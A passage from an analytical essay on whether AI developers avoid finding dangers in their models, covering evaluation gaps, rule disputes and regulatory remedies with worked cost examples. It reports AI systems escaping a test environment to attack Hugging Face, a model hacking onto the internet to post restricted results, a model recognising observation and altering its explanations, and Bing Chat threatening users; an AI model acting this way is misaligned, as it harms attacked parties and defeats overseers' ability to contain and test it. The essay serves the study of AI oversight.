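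He remembers urgency and focus in building the ASL-3 protections, which were ambitious but turned out to be achievable. The ASL-4 goals seemed daunting and abstract, and with those he felt the pressure to deny that models were close. The company and the policy were the same in both cases, and the main difference was the burden of the obligations that would be triggered. This fits the economic argument, although the higher thresholds also concern dangers that are harder to test for, which leaves more room for honest disagreement.

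### Missing reports and unwatched agents

A developer can avoid finding a danger by not testing a model, but outsiders usually see only whether it publishes results. In a March 2025 survey, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found no safety evaluation in DeepSeek's report on V3 and only a cursory one in Alibaba's report on Qwen-2. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it disclosed the outcome in one sentence, saying it had detected no meaningful uplift. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

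DeepSeek and Alibaba are poor examples of strategic ignorance. Neither had published a frontier safety policy, so neither had promised to do anything expensive if it found a danger. They may have published no serious tests because nobody required them to. The lack of a requirement could also explain some of the gaps at companies that do have policies.

At OpenAI, haste is the more likely explanation. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that when the company launched Deep Research, a research tool that runs on its o3 model, it rated the model's risk "medium" and promised to publish the supporting evaluations later. In December 2024, it had published safety results for o1 that came from a different version of the model than the one it released. One of its engineers explained that progress was so fast that staff had to write these reports more often,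 and that the tests were meant more to certify that models weren't dangerous than to show everything they could do. This is an ordinary excuse from a busy company, but it also describes tests meant to be passed, which are likely to miss things whether or not anyone fears the result.

Anthropic finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after its own deadline. A company trying to avoid a finding would gain nothing from a three-day delay, so this looks like a scheduling error.

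The events of July 2026 are better evidence that a developer could have looked and did not. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that by the company's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

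OpenAI therefore lacked knowledge that it could have had, and some of its staff had said so. But this doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge *because* of what would follow from having it. Monitoring thousands of agents takes engineers and computing power, and it slows experiments down. California itself accuses OpenAI of haste, blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The legal consequences of knowing were also small. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes a specialist who thinks that the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified as a reportable incident under California's SB 53.

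After July the developers searched for incidents and found many. In November four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which their models had acted without human control. If many of these cases predated the search, the companies already had the evidence in their logs, much as Merck had trial results that it could have pooled. A count that rises as companies search harder suggests that they had searched very little before. However, the plaintiffs benefit from a large number, and a company that widened its definition of an incident would also find more of them.

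California also alleges concealment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If true, this allegation resembles the Avandia case more than the heart trial that Merck never ran, because OpenAI knew about the incidents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour, and that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested either side's account.

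The lawsuit may give developers a new reason to test less. Part of California's complaint is that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it experiments on them. Thorough testers do this to see everything a model can do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A developer could respond by containing its tests better, which would be good, but it could also run fewer tests or leave the safeguards on.

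### Tests with the safeguards on

Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Google noted that this version refused requests more often than earlier models did, but gave no refusal rates. It also let cloud customers train Gemini 1.5 further on data they chose, which could easily have removed the safeguards. Google's tests therefore showed little about what a determined customer could get from the model.

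Bowen and colleagues, the team behind that survey, ran an experiment that shows how much such a test can miss. They first measured four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
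|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last column alone would put o1 in the same group as Gemini, although o1 had far more knowledge. Anyone who got around o1's refusals would have a much more capable assistant than Gemini. The chemistry questions are only a rough measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards.

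Companies differed a good deal in what they tested, and the differences don't closely follow the incentive to avoid finding dangers. Anthropic had the policy with the heaviest consequences for a bad result, yet it tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for help with weapons, which was more likely to reveal a danger. It didn't specify how rarely that version refused. Meta described some of its computer-security tests as running "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests, so some safeguard evidently remained. OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without its safeguards, the fullest account of any company in the survey. If fear of triggering duties had been the main influence, Anthropic ought to have been among the companies that tested only the safeguarded model.

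Google may have had an innocent reason to test the model with its safeguards on, since most customers use that version. The field also had no agreed standard for what to test. Independent evaluators, too, worked mostly with safeguarded models, probably because developers gave them nothing else. Practice has since improved in at least one case, when OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards.

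### Tests that were too easy

A developer can also run a test that doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. The blog Planned Obsolescence follows an imaginary chief executive who wants to know whether a model could help terrorists make a dangerous virus. The model beats nearly everyone on biology questions, but critics answer that anyone could look those facts up. The executive commissions harder questions of the kind the British government's AI Safety Institute used, and the model does about as well as PhD students who had an hour and the internet for each question. Critics reply that knowing facts isn't the same as making an experiment work.

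So the executive tries a test by Future House, a start-up that applies AI to science. The model must work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It does much worse than a trained researcher, and the company releases it. If next year's model passes that test too, critics can still say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment.

At each step, developers clear a model that fails the test and respond to a success only with a harder test. This suits a developer whose obligations begin only when it finds a danger, because no result ever obliges it to act. But the objections at each step are also reasonable, and a developer could accept them in good faith. Models also improved so quickly that tests stopped being useful. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

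The Future House test also shows that testers can fail to draw out a model's full abilities without having a motive to do so. The human experts could use tools and the models could not, so the test may have understated what the models could do. Future House had no frontier model to release and no duty that a low score would help it avoid.

The post proposes a much harder test, to be agreed in advance. Dozens of untrained people would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the rest would have only the internet. The post acknowledges that even then, experts might disagree about whether 5% or 50% of participants would have to succeed before anyone took drastic action. Anthropic's later experience supports this, since it paid for a randomised trial and Karnofsky still found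 the evidence inconclusive. If a developer can spend heavily on a good test and still not get a clear answer, unclear answers from cheaper tests are weak evidence that anyone was avoiding the truth.

Developers have sometimes admitted that their tests were weak. In 2024 one Anthropic employee conceded that an early round of the company's tests had drawn out significantly less than a model's full ability, but maintained that the scores were too far below the threshold for this to matter. That defence is reasonable when scores are far below the threshold, but it weakens as they approach it. In November 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that common safety tests, which may ask a model one question or count its refusals, can miss how it behaves as a conversation develops. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises the research.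 A developer that wanted to keep passing easy tests would have little reason to publish it.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases on one internal benchmark, compared with 18.8% for an earlier model. But Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in other tests Astra began to recognise when OpenAI was observing it and changed its written explanations to suit the study. This casts some doubt on good behaviour in any test. OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and on this evidence the weakness lies in testing methods, a problem no developer has yet solved.

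### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented accusation of lenient judgment concerns how a developer interpreted a rule and has little to do with a test score. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first to be rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

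OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with a High cybersecurity rating, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that its staff had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model had a High rating *in conjunction with* long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said that the model had shown no such autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts agreed.

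Both halves of this defence depend on OpenAI's own judgment. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using proxies while it developed better tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the public rankings for completing tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

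OpenAI also advertised something close to the ability it denied the model had. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* introduces the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The two statements may be compatible, because a task of several hours is long for a programming tool and short compared with weeks of independent work. But without a number for how long "extended" is, OpenAI could use the generous description for customers and the strict one for its safety rules.

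The timing counts against OpenAI. It put the narrower reading in the safety report published with the model, when a lot already depended on the answer. That reading would be much easier to believe if OpenAI had clarified the wording months earlier, before anyone knew how the model would score. The innocent explanation is poor drafting, which is common in new policies. Anthropic had a similar episode in 2024, when it replaced the sample tasks in its first policy and later acknowledged that, because the text was ambiguous, it may have needed to amend the policy first. It said the new tasks made a stronger test.

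California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the complaint. The question arose again after the Hugging Face attack, when Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the same kind of safeguard for models its own staff use on a large scale. California's November lawsuit alleges more broadly that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, though the state's legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance.

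Whoever was right, OpenAI did not hide the High rating or try to avoid it. The dispute was over which duties the rating triggered. A developer can therefore be open about a model's ability and still save money by interpreting a costly duty narrowly.

### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's handling of its AI research thresholds raises a different suspicion, that a company can drop a threshold before it has to say whether a model has crossed it. Under the policy in force until February 2026, the next threshold was a model that could "fully automate" the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A higher threshold concerned dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

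Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 kept roughly the higher threshold and dropped the lower one. Three months later, in May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and in the second quarter the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports these figures from Anthropic.

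These figures don't prove that Claude would have crossed the old threshold. Junior researchers also choose experiments, notice odd results and ask colleagues for help, and "fully automate" is a demanding standard. But the question of whether Claude had crossed it would have been hard to avoid, and after February nobody at Anthropic had to answer it. Karnofsky says Anthropic made the change because the old duties were unreasonable for one company to carry alone and were distorting its risk assessments. If he is right about the distortion, the change was an honest response to a bad rule. It also freed the company from a judgment that had become increasingly awkward. The public record doesn't show how much each consideration contributed to the decision.

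In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the higher threshold, based on what it expected of future models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company always interprets results leniently. By then, however, such a declaration no longer implied a pause, and Anthropic had already finished some of the required work.

### Dangers that developers declared anyway

The strongest evidence against a general habit of avoidance is that developers have repeatedly announced dangers they couldn't prove. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without firm evidence that its model would help novices make weapons. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. Both companies acted as a default duty would have required, although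 they could easily have defended a more generous reading of the inconclusive results.

The burden of these declarations varied greatly. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse took work from many departments, and Karnofsky is unsure whether they were worth the effort. Staff disagreed about what the security half of ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant preventing even a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower standard that the company could probably meet without its most elaborate new controls. A company that declares a danger can still choose how strictly to interpret the obligations that follow.

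OpenAI's High rating for cybersecurity seems to have been less of a burden. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A company has little reason to avoid a finding when the safeguards it triggers are inexpensive. By contrast, OpenAI contested the duty to install safeguards against deception and sabotage, although it published no estimate of what they would cost.

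The Critical rating that OpenAI considered for Astra in August 2026 was more burdensome. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls, and said that the tighter security had required "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI announced this within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when it was already public knowledge that its models could break into another company's systems. A reassuring verdict on a more capable model would have been hard to believe, so OpenAI had less to gain from judging leniently.

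OpenAI's withdrawal of an internal model earlier in the year is more persuasive, because the public knew nothing about it. The model had been told to keep some benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the software site GitHub. No law obliged OpenAI to act. Transformer reports that the company took the model away from its own staff, recorded the misbehaviour and brought the model back after improving the safeguards. One employee said this came "at expense to internal acceleration", meaning that the company's own research suffered.

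OpenAI acted on a finding it could have ignored, but it was slower to tell anyone else. It appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the misbehaviour. In the autumn it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, over safety concerns. The loss may have been temporary, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but avoiding it would still have been a strong reason to judge the results leniently.

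### When a danger helps to sell the model

Sceptics attribute these announcements to self-interest rather than candour, since a finding that a model is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have learned to promote "somewhat scary" results to their own advantage by choosing which ones to feature and which evaluators to give access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating on social media himself, Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. Investors and customers could read the warning as a claim about the model's quality.

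Warnings may also help a company in politics. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the laboratories' views about safety are sincere, but that commercial considerations are a major factor. By one estimate, cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed American models. A law restricting open-weight models would protect the American companies' sales.

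In the earlier example, the firm expects to lose $10 million if it doesn't test and $22 million if it does. If publicity from a finding of danger brought in extra sales worth W million dollars, testing would cost the firm an average of 22 − 0.2W million dollars, because the danger is present 20% of the time. Once W passed 60, testing would be cheaper than not testing, so the firm would have no reason to stay ignorant and might prefer a test that raised false alarms.

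The value of such publicity probably depends on the danger. Finding security flaws takes much the same skill as writing software, which customers pay for. Skill at helping novices culture a virus has little commercial value. A tendency to deceive users would make a model harder to sell, even if it suggested that the model was intelligent. If developers were promoting only the dangers that help sales, they would readily declare cybersecurity findings and resist findings about deception and loss of control. OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern, since the company publicised the cybersecurity rating and disputed the safeguards against deception. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision doesn't fit, because it concerned biological and chemical weapons and led the company to block some harmless requests.

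Some of the alarm inside the companies is also hard to explain as marketing. Business Standard, summarising a report by Axios, describes employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who worry that their most advanced internal models may be too capable to release safely, and some researchers who question whether training more capable ones should continue before safety methods improve. Leaked worries can bring publicity too, but people trying to promote a product are unlikely to question whether training should continue.

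Leicht also argues that if companies publish alarming findings and release the models anyway, the public and regulators get used to ignoring such findings. A developer could then test thoroughly and report frankly without losing anything, which would make its openness less impressive.

### Patterns that could reveal the motive

One sign of lenient judgment would be results that cluster just below a threshold. Within a narrow range around the threshold, honest scores should fall on either side about equally often, but a developer that reruns alarming tests or revises its answer keys would push some of the higher scores below it. Researchers in medicine and economics look for this pattern in published results. Nobody seems to have done so for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and there are too few data to do it. If leniency caused two-thirds of the scores near thresholds to fall below them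 instead of half, a researcher would need about 70 such scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers have published far fewer, many thresholds have no number attached, and a new model often scores well above a threshold that its predecessor didn't approach.

Outside testers could reveal weak testing by finding more than the developer did in the same model. For most of the period this comparison has been impossible, because outsiders generally tested the version with safeguards and would have found less even if the developer had been lenient. METR came close when it judged that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, months before the company declared the main research threshold met. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's reasoning rather than running separate tests, and the two thresholds differ. A proper comparison would give both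 teams equal access and have each record its verdict before seeing the other's. In early December, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of evaluators embedded in the company, which might eventually make this possible.

Comparing a developer's ratings before and after it changed the obligations that a rating triggers would also help. OpenAI rated the model behind Deep Research "medium" while its framework barred the release of any model rated higher. Once the framework allowed the release of High models with safeguards, OpenAI began giving High ratings, first in biology and then in cybersecurity. Anthropic declared its research threshold met nine months after it stopped promising to pause. At both companies, the more serious findings came after the consequences became lighter, as the economic argument would predict.

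Models also improved greatly during those months, so an honest judge would have given them higher ratings over time. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to regrade the older models' test records under the newer criteria, without knowing the company's original verdicts. If several models rated Medium turned out to deserve High, the old consequences probably influenced the original ratings. The developers hold most of the records needed, and none appears to have published such a review.

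## Rules that make finding out worthwhile

Strategic ignorance depends on four conditions: the costly duty applies only after a finding, a finding costs the firm more than ignorance does, outsiders can't tell ignorance from concealment, and the firm controls the testing. Each remedy is meant to remove one of these conditions.

In the worked example, the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Safeguards cost $100 million, an undetected danger costs the firm $50 million and society $1,000 million, and an accurate test costs $2 million. Launching untested costs the firm $10 million on average and testing costs it $22 million, so a remedy has to make up the $12 million difference.

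| Remedy | What it tries to change | What it takes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter consequences | A finding costs more than ignorance | A triggered cost below 40 |
| A penalty for launching untested | A finding costs more than ignorance | An expected penalty above 12 |
| Liability for harm | A finding costs more than ignorance | A loss to the firm above 110 |
| A default duty | The duty applies only after a finding | Safeguards for 100 unless a test clears the model |
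| Required tests and outside testers | The firm controls the testing | A thorough test, whether the firm wants it or not |
| Records of gaps, and protection for staff | Outsiders can't tell ignorance from concealment | A way to see that nobody ran the test |

### Lighter consequences

The public could pay part of the triggered cost to bring the firm's share below 40. If taxpayers paid a little over 60 of the 100, the firm would test and a dangerous model would still get full protection, at an average public cost of about 12 per model. But developers would then receive money for building dangerous models, so they would have less reason to avoid building them, for example by leaving virology papers out of the training data.

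A regulator could also require cheaper safeguards, which usually protect less. If the rule required only the partial fix described earlier, the firm would test and society's expected cost would be 46. Under the full duty, that cost is 22 if the firm tests and 200 if it doesn't. The lighter rule is better unless more than about 87% of firms would test under the full duty. Nobody knows that share for AI developers.

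The firm still bears its share of any harm that lighter safeguards don't prevent. If the partial fix cost 35, the firm would go back to not testing, even though 35 is less than 40. Lighter consequences also don't give a firm a reason to test if it thinks danger is unlikely. If it puts the chance of danger at 1%, an untested launch costs it only 0.5 on average, so it wouldn't pay 2 for a test even if the safeguards were free. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which also softened the consequences of a finding, mostly brought in reports of missing paperwork.

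### A price on ignorance

A regulator can instead penalize untested launches. In the example, an expected penalty of just over 12 is enough. If inspectors would catch only a quarter of untested launches, the fine has to be more than 48.

A flat penalty works worst on the firms that think danger is most likely. A penalty of 12 is enough to make firms test if they put the chance of danger at 20% or less, but a firm that puts it at 50% would still save 15 by not testing. A firm certain of the danger would test only if the penalty exceeded 52. A penalty that high would also push developers of harmless models into pointless tests, since a test in the example is worth its cost to society only when the chance of danger is above about 0.2%.

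Penalties for skipping the test work better when combined with lighter consequences for finding a danger. If a finding costs the firm no more than an undetected danger would, which is 50 here, the only reason to skip the test is its price. An expected penalty of just over 2 would then be enough to make every firm test, whatever it suspected. The regulator would still have to define what counts as a test, because a firm that could comply with a token one would be almost as well off as before.

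In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) worked out how to tie fines to a firm's effort to investigate. In their model, a firm can't repair a harm without first investigating, but investigating makes the regulator more likely to detect the harm. In their example, it raises the chance of detection from 15% to 30%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a $1 million harm exists, and a 30% chance that the firm is fined if it does. A firm that has found the harm will make the right decision about repairing it if its expected fine is also $1 million, which requires a fine of about $3.3 million. But a firm that never looked expects to pay only $500,000. Looking and repairing the harm would save society $1 million but save the firm only $500,000. If the firm looked and found a harm too expensive to repair, its expected fine would double. Doubling the fine doesn't solve the problem,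 because a firm that found the harm would then expect to pay $2 million for a $1 million harm. A negligence rule, which fines firms only for harms worth repairing, removes the extra fine for looking but still leaves the reward for looking too small.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging about $3.3 million to a firm that investigated and $6.7 million to one that didn't. Each then expects to pay $1 million, so investigating no longer makes the firm worse off. Since the regulator usually can't see which firms investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose three ways to infer it.

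One rule would base the fine on how the regulator found the harm. In the example, a revealing document exposes 70% of the investigating firms that are caught, compared with 20% of the others. If the fine is $1.33 million when a document exposes the harm and $8 million otherwise, both kinds of firm expect to pay $1 million. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, which seems to be a slip, because the expected fines would then be $790,000 and $970,000.) A firm would no longer have to fear its own files, since a revealing document would lower its fine.

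The regulator can also offer a lower fine to firms that disclose what they found. A firm would pay $1 million for a harm it reported and $6.7 million for one that the regulator discovered, so any firm that had looked for harms would rather report what it found. This works only if the reports are truthful, and a firm could admit to small harms to draw attention away from larger ones.

They call the last method "inverse negligence". The regulator adds a fine when it detects a harm that the firm would have repaired if it had known. An AI developer would therefore pay a higher fine for a dangerous flaw that its engineers could have fixed in days than for one that nobody knew how to fix. The regulator would need to know how much repairs cost, and often its only source would be the developer.

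There are few leading AI developers and they already publish test reports, so a regulator could see much of their effort directly. But it would have very few cases from which to estimate the chances of detection. A developer that knew of a danger and left it alone could also pay less than one that never looked, whereas criminal law generally punishes the firm that knew about the danger more severely. That would be hard to defend after a disaster. Pfaff and Sanchirico also assume that fines can be as large as needed, but a firm can't pay for a harm that exceeds its assets.

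### Liability and its limits

If courts made the firm bear more than 11% of the harm to society, or 110, it would test. But someone would first have to trace the harm to the model. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms caused by many AI systems interacting, unless the law changes significantly, because the cause of those harms is so hard to show.

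A firm also can't lose more than it owns. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between a cautious release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, which makes the developer pay whether or not it was careful, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

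His second example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. Without safety measures, the risk is 2%. The table adds the expected costs, in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Firm's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
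| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic measures. If a court would excuse a firm that took the advanced measures, the firm would choose those, because its total cost would be 50 instead of 60. If the court would excuse only a firm that took the comprehensive measures, the firm would go back to the basic ones and risk being held liable. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger sets. But with his numbers, the incentive is large enough only for the advanced set, so a court that required the comprehensive measures could lead the firm to take only the basic ones.

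It is unclear how often this limit matters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, meaning too poor to pay what a court might award. All the leading developers could probably pay for the $1 billion harm in the worked example, but none could pay for an engineered pandemic.

Liability can also discourage testing. A test of a new model might show that the version customers have used for months is dangerous, and injured people could use the result in court. Ramakrishnan argues that any duty to compensate victims discourages testing to some degree, and that the effect is especially troubling for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. A developer facing a ruinous judgment also has less to lose from further risks, and may race ahead in the hope of earning enough to survive.

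He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harms someone and hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover the incident, or hadn't hired competent independent evaluators. In the worked example, more than 60 in extra damages for failing to test would be enough to make testing worthwhile, and a firm that tested honestly but missed the danger would still pay only 50. After a catastrophe, executives who hadn't hired independent evaluators could be personally liable, so the firm's bankruptcy would not protect them.

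Under negligence, a company's lawyers can also tell its executives that testing at least as well as the best developers will help them in court, which they couldn't say under strict liability. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, so that a developer couldn't win merely because it had no documents for the victim's lawyers to find. But he doubts that any change to liability could fully offset the incentive not to investigate, so he concludes that the law must require developers to do it.

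### Safeguards unless a test clears the model

Under a default duty, the firm must spend 100 on safeguards unless it tests the model and finds it safe. Testing costs it 22, so it saves 78 by testing. This is by far the strongest incentive of any remedy here. The Food and Drug Administration similarly required diabetes drug makers to show that their drugs did not raise heart risk too much.

The firm then wants a lenient test. If the regulator accepted a test that caught nothing, the firm's expected cost would fall from 22 to 12 and society's would rise to 202. If the regulator knew how good the test was and enforced the 5% limit described earlier, society's expected cost would be about 60.

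A default duty is most expensive when no available test can clear a safe model, because every developer then has to pay for safeguards. In the worked example, society would still lose less than it would from untested launches (100 compared with 200). But if only 5% of models were dangerous, developers would spend 100 to prevent an expected harm of 50. Lawmakers can reduce this waste by applying the duty only to large models, though a small model trained on the right biological data could then escape it.

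### Required effort and records of what is missing

A law can order the firm to test, as the European Union's AI Act does, but the firm still has a reason to test badly. Suppose a cursory test costs 1 instead of 2 and catches half of the dangerous models. The firm's expected cost would fall from 22 to 16, mostly because it would find fewer dangers, while society's would rise from 22 to 111.

The law therefore has to specify how hard the developer must try. It could set the number of attempts and the staff time, and require tests on a version without safeguards. Fixed figures like those in Anthropic's first policy go out of date, so a relative standard might last longer. For example, the law could require a developer to give its model the same tools and as many attempts on biology tests as it gets on the coding tests whose scores the developer advertises. Even so, testers can put in the required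 hours without much imagination, and an inspector would struggle to prove that they had.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the first aim of AI regulation should be to bring out evidence about the risks. They are responding to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of danger before governments act. One group of 17 researchers wrote that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies a highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it.

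A duty triggered by finding a danger has a similar flaw, because it depends on evidence from the firm that would bear the duty's cost. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for policies that would elicit evidence, and see substantial room for improvement in the United States, the European Union, China and four other countries. They also favour documentation that courts can later demand, because it gives companies a reason to take care.

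Such documentation could list the dangerous-capability tests that a developer did not run, why it skipped each one, and who made the decision. In the example, this record wouldn't close the gap of 12 by itself, but it would allow the other remedies to be smaller. A regulator that could see every untested launch would need a fine of just over 12 instead of 48. Lying in the record would also be concealment, which courts already know how to punish.

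The record's weakness is that developers write it. They could hide an important omission among hundreds of trivial ones, or give "insufficient time" as the reason for every omission. If developers also had to estimate the chance of danger, one that believed it was 30% would be tempted to write 1%, since its real estimate could show a jury that it had been reckless. Regulators could compare the written estimates with staff messages from the time, but only if they could get those messages.

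### Testers the firm neither picks nor pays

If an outside body ran the accurate test in the example, the firm could not lower its expected cost, which would be 22, or 20 if someone else paid for the test. If the firm chose its own tester, it would gain from choosing a lenient one. A tester that missed half of the dangers would save the firm 5, so the firm would pay that tester up to 5 more than an honest one.

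Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. AI developers' scores might likewise cluster just below a threshold if the developers judged leniently.

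A two-year field experiment changed the market for audits to give auditors an incentive to report accurately. The auditors then reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants also reduced their emissions, which matters most because it shows that honest measurement changed the plants' behavior as well as the reports the regulator received.

The legal limit in Gujarat applied whether or not an auditor found a violation, and pollution is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help a novice make a virus. The trial is therefore better evidence about testers' honesty than about their skill. But it is evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, even under the condition in Anthropic's draft federal bill that payment must not affect the evaluators' independence.

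Evaluators can depend on the companies they test for more than payment. Ramakrishnan points out that many leading independent evaluators come from those companies, and that some probably still own shares in them. Evaluators also rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the companies. A law could guarantee access and fund evaluators through a levy on developers, but it couldn't quickly train people who had never worked at a leading company. Every outside team with an unprotected model also creates another opportunity for theft.

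Developers have their own worries about outside review. Karnofsky notes that a reviewer could publish an unreasonable conclusion drawn from secret information, and that the company would find it hard to rebut without revealing the secrets. He also worries about conflicts of interest, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may donate to them. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations to do broad external reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by promising to use them.

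### Staff who report

Employees often know things that outsiders can't see, and a law can protect those who tell a regulator. But if the law protects only those who reveal dangerous results, it could make strategic ignorance more attractive, because a developer that never runs the test has no result for anyone to reveal.

In the example, a firm that tested, found the danger and hid it would expect to pay 12 even if nobody found out. Not testing costs 10, so a firm that cared only about its costs would prefer ignorance to concealment. Whistleblower protection therefore has to cover an employee who reports that a manager cancelled a test, cut it short or forbade staff to repeat it. Such a report would also help a court decide whether the firm had been wilfully blind.

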